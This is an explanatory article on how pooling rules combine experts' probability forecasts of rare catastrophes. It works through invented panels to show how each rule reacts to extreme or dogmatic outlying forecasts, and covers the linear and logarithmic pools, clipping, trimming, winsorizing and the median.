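# How pooling rules treat dogmatic outliers when estimating catastrophic tail risks

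## What does it mean to pool forecasts of a rare catastrophe?

Pooling means combining several people's probabilities for an event into one, using a formula called a pooling rule. The need for it arises when someone has to act on a risk that advisers judge differently, as happens in meteorology, epidemiology, economic policy and national security. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, begin with a governor who must decide whether to evacuate Miami before a hurricane. Three equally credible weather models put the chance of a direct hit at 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor wants a single probability.

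On those figures the choice of rule matters only moderately. The simple average is 35% and the median 25%, and a governor who would evacuate at one would probably evacuate at the other. Now suppose a minister asks ten specialists how likely it is that a war or a pandemic will kill a large part of humanity this century. Nine give answers ranging from 0.1% to 10%, and the tenth says either 99% or one in a million. The highest and lowest answers then differ by a factor of about a thousand in the first case and 100,000 in the second, compared with seven for the weather models. With a spread this wide, a single forecaster can determine the combined figure under one rule and hardly affect it under another.

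### Probability, odds and log-odds

Pooling rules differ largely in the scale on which they average forecasts. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
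| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 to 999,999 | −13.82 |

Probabilities of 0.1% and one in a million differ by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but their log-odds are slightly further apart than those of 50% and 0.1%. Each further division of the probability by ten lowers the log-odds by about 2.3, without limit, and a probability of exactly 0 has log-odds of minus infinity.

Log-odds are a natural scale for beliefs because of Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to be positive for people who have it as for people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, so the patient's probability of having the disease rises from 0.1% to about 1%. This adds 2.3 to the log-odds, as it would from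 any starting point. The difference between two forecasts in log-odds therefore measures how much evidence it would take to move from one to the other.

### The pooling rules

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the forecasts of n people and w₁, w₂, …, wₙ for weights that add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The logarithmic pool is the weighted mean of the log-odds, turned back into a probability. It is the p that satisfies

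ln(p/(1−p)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1−p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1−pₙ))

For a yes/no question, logarithmic pooling is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. In Neyman's interpretation, if the forecasters all started from the same probability and then saw different evidence, the pooled forecast is the belief of an imaginary forecaster whose evidence had the average strength of theirs.

Linear and logarithmic pooling can give very different results even with only two forecasts. Suppose one person puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, another puts it at 50%, and both have equal weight. The linear pool is 25.05%. The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds, −6.91 and 0, to get −3.45, which is a probability of about 3%, a figure that also appears in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022). Both results are correct midpoints on different scales, since linear pooling uses percentage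 points and logarithmic pooling uses log-odds, which measure strength of evidence.

The weights let an aggregator count better forecasters more heavily, if the aggregator can identify them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a study of how to combine forecasts by language models, uses the linear and logarithmic pools as its main rules and learns the weights from historical forecasts. A catastrophe that has never happened has no directly comparable record to learn from, so equal weights are the obvious default, and all the calculations below use them.

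The remaining rules start by sorting the forecasts from lowest to highest, q₁ ≤ q₂ ≤ … ≤ qₙ. To form a trimmed mean, one drops the k lowest and the k highest and averages what is left:

trimmed mean = (qₖ₊₁ + … + qₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k)

Weiss, Raviv and Roetzer (2018), in *Forecast Combinations in R using the ForecastComb Package*, write that a trimmed mean typically drops 10% of the forecasts at each end, which on a panel of ten means the lowest and the highest. The trimmed mean is the simple average when nothing is dropped, and the median when as many forecasts as possible are dropped. The median is the middle forecast, or the mean of the middle two if the panel has an even number of members.

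The winsorized mean is gentler. It keeps every forecaster but replaces the k lowest forecasts with the lowest one kept, and the k highest with the highest one kept:

winsorized mean = (k·qₖ₊₁ + qₖ₊₁ + … + qₙ₋ₖ + k·qₙ₋ₖ) / n

Weiss's software documentation, *Winsorized Mean Forecast Combination*, credits the formula for the winsorized mean to Jose and Winkler's *Simple robust averages of forecasts* (2008). If one forecaster on a panel says 99% and the next-highest says 10%, the formula counts the 99% forecast as a second forecast of 10%.

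These rules are older than the literature on probabilities. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, trace the subject back at least to Francis Galton, who in 1906 visited a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The average of 787 guesses was very close to the true weight. The median was within nine pounds of it, and Galton argued for the median as the voice of the people. Researchers have not settled whether the mean or the median does better for guesses of that kind. Wang and colleagues report that the median, the trimmed mean and the winsorized mean are less sensitive to extreme forecasts than the simple average. Whether this lower sensitivity is an advantage depends on why the forecast is extreme.

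### What makes an outlier dogmatic

A dogmatic outlier is a forecast near 0 or 1, far from the rest of the panel's, that the forecaster would not change in response to ordinary evidence. Forecasters can also give extreme numbers they are willing to update, or refuse to update moderate ones.

A forecaster who puts a catastrophe at one in a million is extreme but not dogmatic, because evidence can still change her mind. If she multiplies her odds by ten for each independent piece of evidence that is ten times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't, six pieces will bring her to about 50%. If a colleague forecasts exactly 0 and means it literally, no evidence of this kind can move him, because zero odds multiplied by any finite number are still zero. But he may mean only that the probability is too small to be worth writing out.

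A forecaster who gives an unexceptional estimate, such as 5%, and would keep it after any argument is dogmatic without being an outlier. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records on short-range questions, to discuss threats to humanity's survival. The participants had four months and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. This could reflect dogmatism or a reasonable response to weak arguments, and the lack of movement alone does not show which.

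A pooling rule takes only the number as its input, and the same number can have different causes. Suppose most of a panel forecasts about 1% and one forecaster enters 0.01%. She may be dogmatic, or she may have meant a probability of 0.01, which is 1%, and typed it into a box that expected a percentage.

She may also have had a reason to exaggerate. Neyman describes a weather forecaster, Skylar, who believes that tomorrow has a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain, and whose pay equals the probability she gave to whatever happens. Reporting these beliefs honestly earns her 0.54 on average, while reporting 100% sun earns her 0.70, so she has an incentive to claim certainty. A risk panelist who wants to raise or lower the combined figure, and who knows how the staff will pool the forecasts, has a similar motive.

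An outlying forecaster sometimes has information that the others lack. In another of Neyman's examples, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. An expert who has looked under the first bed and seen nothing puts the probability that the monster is there at 0.04%, while someone who has not looked anywhere might reasonably say one in three. A pooling rule that discards the expert's extreme forecast also discards the only observation anyone has made.

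### Grading forecasts

Skylar's pay scheme fails because it rewards her for saying something she does not believe. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster expects her best score when she reports her real probability. Researchers mostly use two such rules.

For a yes/no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 if nothing happens and 0.980 if the catastrophe occurs. A forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001 if nothing happens and 0.998 if the catastrophe occurs.

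The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. If the catastrophe occurs, a forecast of 1% scores −4.6, a forecast of 0.1% scores −6.9, and a forecast of exactly 0 scores minus infinity.

Neyman and Roughgarden point out that choosing between the scores is partly a value judgment, because the logarithmic score treats 0.01 and 0.001 as quite different forecasts while the Brier score treats them as very similar. They also proved that the linear pool matches the Brier score and the logarithmic pool matches the logarithmic score. For the two forecasters at 0.1% and 50%, the linear pool of 25.05% beats the average of their individual Brier scores by 0.062, whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic pool of about 3% beats the average of their logarithmic scores by 0.32, again on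 either outcome. Any other pooled figure would have a smaller margin under the same score on one of the outcomes. A decision-maker who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.1% therefore has some reason to average log-odds, though the argument assumes that the weights are right and does not show whether the forecasters know anything.

### Why tail risks are a special case

A tail risk is a very unlikely event with very large losses. Galton could compare his crowd's guesses with the ox's measured weight, but most tail risks have few or no past cases to check forecasts against. Even where some physical record exists, estimates can differ widely. Asteroids are a relatively easy case because researchers can count craters on the Moon, yet published estimates of the chance that an asteroid wipes out humanity within a century include one in a million and one in 300 million.

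Proper scores do not make up for a lack of data. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that evaluating rare events can require large samples even when suitable scores are available. Suppose one forecaster puts the probability of an event at 0.1% per trial and another puts it at 0.01%. If the event never happens in a thousand independent trials, the first forecaster gave that outcome a probability of 37% and the second gave it 90%, so the evidence favours the second by a factor of only about two and a half. If each trial is a century of human history, collecting even that much evidence would take 100,000 years.

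Forecasters get so little feedback that they have no good way to learn whether their "very unlikely" should be one in a thousand or one in a million, and their answers spread over many orders of magnitude. Karger said in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

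The probability scale also tends to make forecasts of tail risks look skewed, with a cluster near zero and a long tail upwards, even when the underlying disagreement is roughly even in both directions. On a panel centred on 1%, a forecaster can be at most one percentage point below the centre but up to 99 points above it. Forecasts ten times smaller and ten times larger than the centre differ from it by 0.9 and 9 points respectively. In log-odds, they are nearly the same distance from the centre, 2.3 below and 2.4 above.

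### An example panel

An invented panel of ten forecasters illustrates these effects. Nine put the probability of some catastrophe at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10%. The tenth is the outlier, whose estimate may be far below or far above the rest. Without the outlier, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | Pooled probability of the nine |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.54% |
| Winsorized mean, one forecast replaced at each end | 2.01% |
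| Trimmed mean, one forecast dropped at each end | 1.83% |
| Logarithmic pool | 1.20% |
| Median | 1.00% |

None of the nine members is dogmatic or even especially extreme, yet the linear pool is already more than twice the logarithmic pool. The members who forecast 5% and 10% account for about two-thirds of the linear pool's total, and the four who forecast about 1% or 2% have little influence on it.

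## How far can one extreme forecaster move the linear and the logarithmic pool?

The choice between the two pools hardly matters for forecasts in the middle of the scale. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) apply a range of formulas to two reports of 30% and 80%. The linear pool gives 55% and the logarithmic pool gives 57%. They also prove that, for two forecasters with equal weights, both pools always fall on the same side of 50%, so the choice of pool can't change a decision that depends only on whether an event is more likely than not.

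People prepare for catastrophes even when they think the probability is well below 50%. Their decisions can depend on whether it is, for example, 0.1%, 1% or 10%, and in that range one panel member can make the linear and logarithmic pools give very different estimates.

### The linear pool has a fixed allowance

Suppose one forecaster has weight w and gives the probability x, and let m be the weighted average of everyone else's forecasts. The linear pool is then

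p = (1 − w)m + wx

As x runs from 0 to 1, p rises from (1 − w)m to (1 − w)m + w. She can therefore move p by at most w, whatever the others forecast. On a panel of ten with equal weights, that is ten percentage points.

In a linear pool, a forecaster with a tenth of the weight can move the result within a range of ten percentage points. That range is modest if the others average 50%, but it is four times their average if they average 2.5%. In the second case, nearly all of the range lies above their average: a forecast of exactly 0 lowers the pool only to 2.25%, while a forecast of 100% raises it to 12.25%.

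If a forecaster with weight w raises her forecast to x, the linear pool cannot fall below wx, because the others cannot contribute less than zero. On an equally weighted panel of ten, one forecast of 90% keeps the linear pool at 9% or higher, even if the other nine members all answer 0. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, liken linear pooling to a random dictatorship, in which one draws a member by lot and adopts her opinion. A one-in-ten chance of adopting the 90% forecast adds 9 percentage points to the pool, whatever the other members forecast.

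### The logarithmic pool has no limit

The same derivation works for the logarithmic pool if log-odds replace probabilities. Write ℓ for the forecaster's log-odds, M for the weighted average of the others' log-odds and L for the pooled log-odds:

L = (1 − w)M + wℓ

In the logarithmic pool, an extreme forecaster with weight w again moves the result by w times her own movement, but the movement is now in log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. If she multiplies her odds by ten, she multiplies the pooled odds by 10^w, which is about 1.26 on an equally weighted panel of ten. That change is small, but she can move the pooled probability as close to 0 or 1 as she likes by making her own forecast extreme enough.

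Translated back into probabilities, the effect of a small change in her forecast is

dp/dx = w · p(1 − p) / (x(1 − x))

For the linear pool, the corresponding sensitivity is w. The two rules are equally sensitive to a forecaster who agrees with the pooled result (x = p), but their sensitivities diverge as her estimate moves away from it. If she is far below the pooled result, x(1 − x) is tiny and the logarithmic pool responds strongly to changes in her estimate. If she is near 50% while the pooled result is in the tail, x(1 − x) is large and the logarithmic pool barely responds.

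In the example panel, the linear pool responds more to a change in a high forecast, while the logarithmic pool responds more to a change in a very low one. If the tenth member raises her forecast from 40% to 60%, the linear pool rises from 6.3% to 8.3% and the logarithmic pool from 1.78% to 1.93%. If she instead moves from one in a million to two in a million, the linear pool rises by only 0.00001 percentage points. The logarithmic pool rises from 0.47% to 0.51%, more than 3,000 times as much.

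### The example panel with a tenth member

The nine ordinary members keep their forecasts, and a tenth joins them.

| Tenth forecast | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| None (the nine alone) | 2.54% | 1.20% |
| Exactly 1 | 12.3% | 100% |
| 99% | 12.2% | 2.90% |
| 90% | 11.3% | 2.30% |
| One in a million | 2.29% | 0.47% |
| One in a trillion | 2.29% | 0.12% |
| Exactly 0 | 2.29% | 0 |

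When a tenth member forecasts 90%, the linear pool's estimate more than quadruples, and her forecast alone accounts for four-fifths of the new figure. The logarithmic pool's estimate slightly less than doubles. If she instead forecasts one in a million, one in a trillion or zero, the linear pool gives 2.29% in all three cases. The logarithmic pool's estimate falls by a factor of four when her forecast drops from one in a million to one in a trillion, and it falls to zero when her forecast is zero.

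The rules also differ in what the tenth member must forecast to double or halve the figure the other nine produce. To double the linear pool, she needs to forecast only 28%. No forecast of hers can halve it, and even if half of a large panel forecast exactly 0, the linear pool would fall only to half the remaining members' average forecast. To double the odds in the logarithmic pool, she must forecast about 93%, and to halve them, about one in 84,000. Each forecast differs from the nine's pooled odds by a factor of roughly a thousand, because she has one-tenth of the weight and 2 to the power 10 is 1,024.

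The linear pool is also insensitive to low forecasts, even when most of the panel makes them. Suppose the tenth member stays at 90%, but new evidence leads the other nine to cut their forecasts by a factor of 1,000, to between one in a million and one in ten thousand. The linear pool falls only from 11.3% to its floor of 9.0%, while the logarithmic pool falls from 2.3% to 0.0046%, a factor of 500. A reader who saw only the linear figures would conclude that little had changed, although nine of the ten experts had drastically revised their views.

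The logarithmic pool has no built-in lean towards low answers. In log-odds, 99% lies about as far above the other nine members' pooled figure as one in a million lies below it. The first forecast multiplies the pooled odds by 2.5, and the second divides them by 2.6. Its results tend to lean low because people give extremely low probabilities more readily than extremely high ones. An engineer's calculation can easily return one in a trillion, especially if it leaves out the chance that the calculation is wrong. The forecast that would move the pool equally far upwards is 99.9999993%, and hardly anyone who fears a catastrophe writes down a number like that. To raise the logarithmic pool to 10%, the tenth member would have to allow only about one chance in 50 million that the catastrophe does *not* happen.

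Larger panels reduce both effects because the outlier's weight, w, shrinks. Suppose eleven people give each of the nine ordinary forecasts, making 99 members, and one outlier joins them. A forecast of 90% from her raises the linear pool to 3.4%, and a forecast of one in a trillion lowers the logarithmic pool to 0.95%. If these shifts are errors, they are tolerable. But a forecast of exactly 0 still brings the logarithmic pool to 0.

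### Should a low forecast count for so much?

The usual argument for the logarithmic pool's sensitivity to extreme forecasts assumes that the extreme forecaster is an insider. In the standard example, an outsider with no special knowledge puts an event at 10%, while an insider with privileged information considers it very unlikely. If the insider says 0.1%, the logarithmic pool of the two forecasts is 1.04%, and if she says 0.01%, it is 0.33%. The linear pool is about 5% in both cases. Her second forecast expresses ten times as much confidence that the event won't happen, and averaging the probabilities loses that information.

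Unequal weights do not fix the linear pool, although an aggregator who knew in advance that the insider was better informed, as the story tells us, would use them. If the insider gets nine-tenths of the weight, the linear pool is 1.09% when she says 0.1% and 1.01% when she says 0.01%. These levels are more sensible, but the tenfold difference between her answers still almost disappears, because the outsider's 10% keeps the pool above 1%.

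Neyman's monster example is a similar case if a second expert checks the second bed. Each expert gives 0.04% to the bed she has checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. Together, their observations show that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The linear pool gives that bed only 49.98% and leaves about 25% on each of the beds the experts found empty. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%. It comes much closer to the truth because it lets low forecasts dominate, and each low forecast here is based on an observation.

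Alex Mennen takes the other side in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. Mennen accepts that it looks odd for 0.1% and 0.0000000001% to have almost the same effect when averaged with 10%, but argues that one unreliable source in a large group can shift an average of log-odds by any amount and an average of probabilities only slightly. On the example panel, a member who knew the other nine forecasts could bring the logarithmic pool to 0.1% by entering about one in 5.6 trillion, without any evidence for that figure.

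Mennen also disputes the assumption that an extreme forecast must rest on strong evidence. Before someone flips a coin twenty times, one expert gives every possible sequence of heads and tails the same probability, a little under one in a million. A second expert gives 10% to one particular sequence. The first expert's forecast for that sequence is far more extreme, but it assumes only that the coin is fair. The second expert must know something remarkable or be badly mistaken. For the yes/no question of whether that sequence will come up, the logarithmic pool of the two forecasts is 0.03% and the linear pool is 5%. If the second expert has good grounds, the logarithmic pool gives far too little weight to the only real information available.

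A forecast is informative to the extent that it differs from the forecaster's starting point, which for rare events is far below 50%. A reader who replied to Mennen's essay simulated an event whose probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, with each expert seeing it at a random moment. Experts who look later tend to see a probability closer to 0 or 1, so the more extreme forecasts are on average better informed. Averaging log-odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, but this result depends on the 50% starting point. If everyone starts at one in a million, a forecaster who still says one in a million may have learned nothing, while one who says 10% is reporting an enormous update.

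The same ambiguity affects high outliers. Another reader imagined ten people estimating the chance that random numbers will win a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten. The linear pool is about 1%, which would wrongly make the ticket look like an excellent investment. The logarithmic pool is about one in 20 million, which is five times too high but harmless. A reply kept the numbers but changed the question to the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a given genetic sequence. Nine people judge by the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked it up in a database, found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. Here one would want to keep the tenth estimate and discard the other nine. Each pool gives the same result in both cases because it uses only the probabilities, not the reasons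 behind them.

*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* shows how much damage one extreme, wrong forecast can do to a logarithmic pool. The paper studies an aggregator who has to learn the pool's weights over many rounds, and it begins with an example in which she cannot succeed. In the first round, an adversary picks whichever of two experts has at least half the weight and has him call an event almost impossible. The other expert says 50%, and the event happens. If the first expert said two in a billion and the weights were equal, the pool would give the event a probability of 0.0045% and get a logarithmic score of −10, against −0.69 for the second expert. The second expert is certain and right in every later round, so the aggregator can never make up the difference. The adversary can make that difference as large as he likes by making the first forecast more extreme.

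The paper avoids this result by assuming that the experts are calibrated, meaning that events to which an expert gives 10% happen 10% of the time. When a calibrated expert gives an event a probability of two in a billion, it almost never happens, so it makes sense to trust her estimate. The guarantee also holds under the weaker assumption that no expert understates a probability by more than some fixed factor. Researchers can check this assumption on questions with a long record, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

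### A forecast of exactly zero

If one member forecasts exactly 0, the logarithmic pool also gives 0, because no finite log-odds from the other members can offset minus infinity. Lee and colleagues call this the veto effect and note that any member with a weight above zero can cause it, however small the weight. No single member can veto the others in this way under the linear pool.

Whether a veto is desirable depends on what the probabilities represent. In Lee and colleagues' model, they represent the preferences of parts of a neural network, so the veto prevents outcomes that are unacceptable to any part. On a risk panel, where they represent beliefs, the veto favours whoever is most certain that nothing will go wrong. If nine specialists put the probability of a pandemic at 10% and a tenth puts it at 0, the panel will report a probability of 0.

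Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012) call this behaviour the 0/1 forcing property in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*. A probability of 1 for an event is a probability of 0 for its absence, so a single forecast of exactly 1 forces the logarithmic pool to 100%. This is sometimes useful to geologists modelling how layers of sediment follow one another, because it lets one source rule a layer out. Such a source's zero usually comes from the physical rules of the process, unlike the zero of a panelist who feels certain about the next century.

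Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use the confusingly similar name "zero preservation" for a much weaker property, which requires the pooled probability to be 0 when *every* individual says 0. The linear pool satisfies this requirement and gives 0 only in that case, whereas the logarithmic pool gives 0 if even one member says 0.

Theorists often exclude forecasts of zero by definition. Neyman defines the logarithmic pool only for forecasts that give every outcome a probability above zero, and Dietrich and List observe that some pooling functions have a similarly restricted domain. This restriction is reasonable in a theorem, but it doesn't help someone with ten completed questionnaires when one of the experts has answered 0.

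If one member says 0 and another says 1, the logarithmic pool is undefined. Tammet and colleagues point out that the calculation becomes 0 divided by 0, and that a program that returns 50% is using its own convention rather than the pooling rule. Nor is 50% a natural default, because the pool can approach any value, depending on how the two forecasts approach 0 and 1. Suppose two forecasters have equal weights, and one puts the probability at one in a million while the other is almost certain the event will happen. If the second allows one chance in a million of being wrong, the pool is 50%. If she allows one in ten thousand, it is 9%, and if she allows one in a hundred million, it is 91%. The linear pool of 0 and 1 with equal weights is 50%, although neither forecaster holds that view.

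### Clipping, and who chooses the clip

The usual fix is to clip the forecasts before pooling them, which means confining them to a range that excludes 0 and 1. Forecasts below the range move up to its lower end, and those above it move down to its upper end. Allard and colleagues suggest 0.001 to 0.999 as an example. Every forecast then has finite log-odds, which removes both the veto and the deadlock.

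Clipping to between 0.1% and 99.9% changes only the tenth forecast in the example panel, because the nine ordinary members' forecasts are already within that range. Someone might choose a different limit, though, and the logarithmic pool's result depends heavily on that choice.

| Closest permitted distance from 0 or 1 | Logarithmic pool if the tenth member says 0 | Logarithmic pool if she says 1 |
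|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.94% | 3.6% |
| One in a million | 0.47% | 7.0% |
| One in a billion | 0.24% | 13% |
| One in a trillion | 0.12% | 23% |
| No clipping | 0 | 100% |

The ten forecasts are the same in every row. When one of them is 0, a limit of one in a thousand gives almost exactly twice the pooled probability that a limit of one in a million gives. When one of them is 1, the limit of one in a thousand gives the lower probability. An analyst who picks the limit after seeing the forecasts can therefore move the result in whichever direction she prefers, and even one who doesn't mean to influence the result has in effect made up the tenth forecast herself.

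Clipping at equal distances from 0 and 1 resolves the deadlock when both extremists join the nine ordinary members, but the extremists still affect the result. Their clipped log-odds are equal and opposite, so together they have the same effect on the logarithmic pool as two forecasts of 50%. The logarithmic pool of all eleven is therefore 2.6% whatever the clipping limit, more than double the 1.20% of the nine alone. The linear pool of the eleven is 11.2%, which is even further from what the ordinary members think.

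A wide clip can also change forecasts that nobody meant to change. An online form that accepts only whole percentages from 1 to 99 clips at 1%. On the example panel, it would raise the forecasts of 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.5% to 1%, along with the tenth member's 0. The logarithmic pool would then be 1.8%, one and a half times what the other nine members produce without her. The published estimate would be higher even though the added member was certain that the catastrophe would not happen, because the form had also raised the other low forecasts.

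No limit is neutral, because the right replacement for a zero depends on what the forecaster meant by it. A forecaster who rounded down from "less than 1%" belongs near the top of the table, and one who has worked through the physics and means one in a trillion belongs near the bottom. The easiest way to find out is to ask the forecaster before pooling.

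## What do trimming, winsorizing and the median do with an outlier?

With clipping, the analyst has to decide how extreme a forecast may be. The trimmed mean, the winsorized mean and the median avoid that decision, because the most extreme forecasts affect them only through their rank. If the lowest forecast on the panel changes from one in a million to 0, the result stays the same. The analyst instead decides how many forecasts to drop or replace at each end.

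### How many bad forecasts can a rule absorb?

Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to bad data by its breakdown point, usually defined as the smallest share of the data that, if corrupted, can push the estimate to infinity. Because probabilities are bounded by 0 and 1, a more useful definition here is the largest share of forecasts that can be arbitrarily wrong while the result is still guaranteed to lie between the lowest and highest sound forecasts.

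| Rule | Breakdown point, panel of ten | Breakdown point, very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0 | 0 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0 | 0 |
| Trimmed mean, 10% dropped at each end | 10% | 10% |
| Winsorized mean, 10% replaced at each end | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 40% | just under 50% |

A single bad forecast can push either pool outside the range of the sound forecasts. On the example panel, a tenth member who forecasts 90% raises the linear pool to 11.3%, above the highest ordinary forecast. Suppose a rule instead sets aside the k lowest and k highest forecasts, and no more than k forecasts are bad. At least one sound forecast must then be at or below the lowest kept forecast, and at least one must be at or above the highest. The average of the kept forecasts therefore stays within the range of the sound ones.

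Trimming and winsorizing can abruptly stop protecting the estimate when there are more outliers than the rule handles. Suppose two members at 90% join the nine ordinary ones, and each rule still trims or replaces only one forecast at each end. The trimmed mean is then 12.5%. The winsorized mean is 18.5%, slightly above the linear pool's 18.4%, because winsorizing replaces one 90% with the other and raises the lowest forecast from 0.1% to 0.3%. The median is 2%. A panel could plausibly include two dogmatic forecasters, since people who share a theory or a teacher tend to be certain of the same things.

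### The example panel with one forecast cut from each end

With a single outlier, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | The nine alone | Tenth member says 90% | Tenth member says one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2.54% | 11.3% | 2.29% |
| Winsorized mean | 2.01% | 3.31% | 1.80% |
| Trimmed mean | 1.83% | 2.85% | 1.61% |
| Trimmed mean in log-odds | 1.25% | 1.63% | 0.91% |
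| Logarithmic pool | 1.20% | 2.30% | 0.47% |
| Median | 1.00% | 1.50% | 1.00% |

If the tenth member switches from one in a million to 90%, the linear and logarithmic pools both rise about fivefold, while each of the other results less than doubles. The trimmed mean stays at 2.85% for any forecast she gives of 10% or more, and the median stays at 1.5% for any forecast of 2% or more.

The trimmed mean rises by one percentage point when she forecasts 90%, even though the rule discards her forecast. Hers is now the highest, so the rule drops it and keeps the 10% forecast it would otherwise have dropped. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski (2026), in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, describe the same effect on panels of sports judges, where the highest score is dropped from the average, but its presence keeps the second-highest score in.

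According to R Documentation's *comb_WA*, Jose and Winkler preferred the winsorized mean because it treats outliers less drastically. On a skewed panel with the outlier at 90%, this milder treatment leaves the winsorized mean further than the trimmed mean from the result for the other nine panelists alone.

The trimmed mean in log-odds is the logarithmic pool of the forecasts that remain after trimming. Probabilities and log-odds put forecasts in the same order, so the rule drops the same forecasts as the ordinary trimmed mean. It can handle a single forecast of 0 without clipping because trimming removes it. But if two members forecast 0 and the rule drops only one forecast from each end, the remaining 0 makes the pooled probability 0.

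*Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, a course text, notes that the median is the same on a linear and a logarithmic scale, but that it uses the data less efficiently because it considers only the middle values. The scale still makes a small difference when a panel has an even number of members. If the two middle estimates are 1% and 2%, their midpoint is 1.5% in probabilities and 1.42% in log-odds.

### What trimming costs when nobody is dogmatic

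Dropping one forecast from each end of a skewed panel removes much more of the total from one end than from the other. Among the nine ordinary members, the 10% forecast makes up 44% of the sum of the forecasts in the linear pool, and the 0.1% forecast makes up 0.4%. Removing both lowers the average from 2.54% to 1.83%, although none of the nine is dogmatic. Further trimming lowers it to 1.50% with two forecasts dropped at each end, 1.33% with three, and 1.00% at the median. In log-odds, the 0.1% and 10% forecasts lie at similar distances from the centre, so dropping them raises the pooled forecast only slightly, from 1.20% to 1.25%.

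The lower figure is a mistake if the member who said 10% is as likely to be right as anyone else. In that case her forecast represents a real part of the risk, and trimming removes it only because it was the largest.

A rule that ignores a bad minority also ignores an informed one. Suppose six members of a panel put a danger at 0.1%, and the other four have seen new data and put it at 50%. The linear pool is 20%, and the trimmed mean with one forecast dropped at each end is 19%. The median is 0.1%, so the new data have no effect on it. In the earlier virus example, the trimmed mean, the winsorized mean and the median all ignore the one person who consulted the database and give one in 100 million. All three also give one in 100 million for the lottery ticket, where it is correct.

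The evidence for moderate trimming comes from questions that eventually resolve. Jose and Winkler found that trimming 10–30% of the forecasts, or winsorizing 15–45%, was slightly more accurate than the simple average on their data and reduced the risk of large errors. They recommended more trimming when the forecasts vary more. Taken literally, that advice would mean very heavy trimming for a catastrophe panel, whose forecasts vary enormously. On a skewed panel, heavy trimming mostly removes the high forecasts that warn of catastrophe. *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) shows how this can go wrong. The median clearly beat the simple average for US states with few or moderate deaths, but lost to it for the hardest-hit states and the nation as a whole.

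With a long record, an aggregator can learn which end to trim. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025) combined 90 methods for forecasting rare, severe losses on the FTSE 100, an index of British shares. It tested trimming each end separately and chose the amount to trim again at each of 1,800 dates. Dropping almost none of the most pessimistic forecasts worked best, but dropping some of the mildest ones helped, increasingly so over time, because the forecasts as a group were not extreme enough.

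Without such a record, an analyst who decides which end to trim after reading the forecasts is choosing the result. For the nine ordinary members, dropping only the lowest forecast gives 2.85%, and dropping only the highest gives 1.61%.

### Trimming as a cure for underconfidence

*Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl, 2014) is the best-known work on trimming probability forecasts. Its purpose was to correct the width of the linear pool rather than to defend against outliers. The forecasters gave whole probability distributions, for example for next year's inflation. Such distributions are underconfident if they are too wide, so that outcomes fall inside their 90% ranges more than 90% of the time.

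The linear pool becomes underconfident as a crowd grows more diverse. Suppose five economists each give a bell-shaped forecast of inflation with a standard deviation of one percentage point, centred on 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4%. The variance of the linear pool is the average of their variances, which is 1, plus the variance of their centres, which is 2. The pool's standard deviation is therefore about 1.7 points, which is wider than any member's, whereas it would be 1 point if all five agreed on the centre.

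*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) showed that the linear pool is underconfident even when every individual forecast has the right width. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) found that, on its measure, this underconfidence equals twice the forecasters' expected disagreement.

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl proposed exterior trimming, which drops the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging. Dropping the economists at 0% and 4% reduces the variance of the centres from 2 to 0.67 and the pool's standard deviation to 1.3 points. One version ranks forecasters by the means of their distributions and drops the outer ones entirely. The other trims separately at each threshold, ranking forecasters by the probability they give to an outcome below it. At each threshold, this second version is the ordinary trimmed mean of those probabilities.

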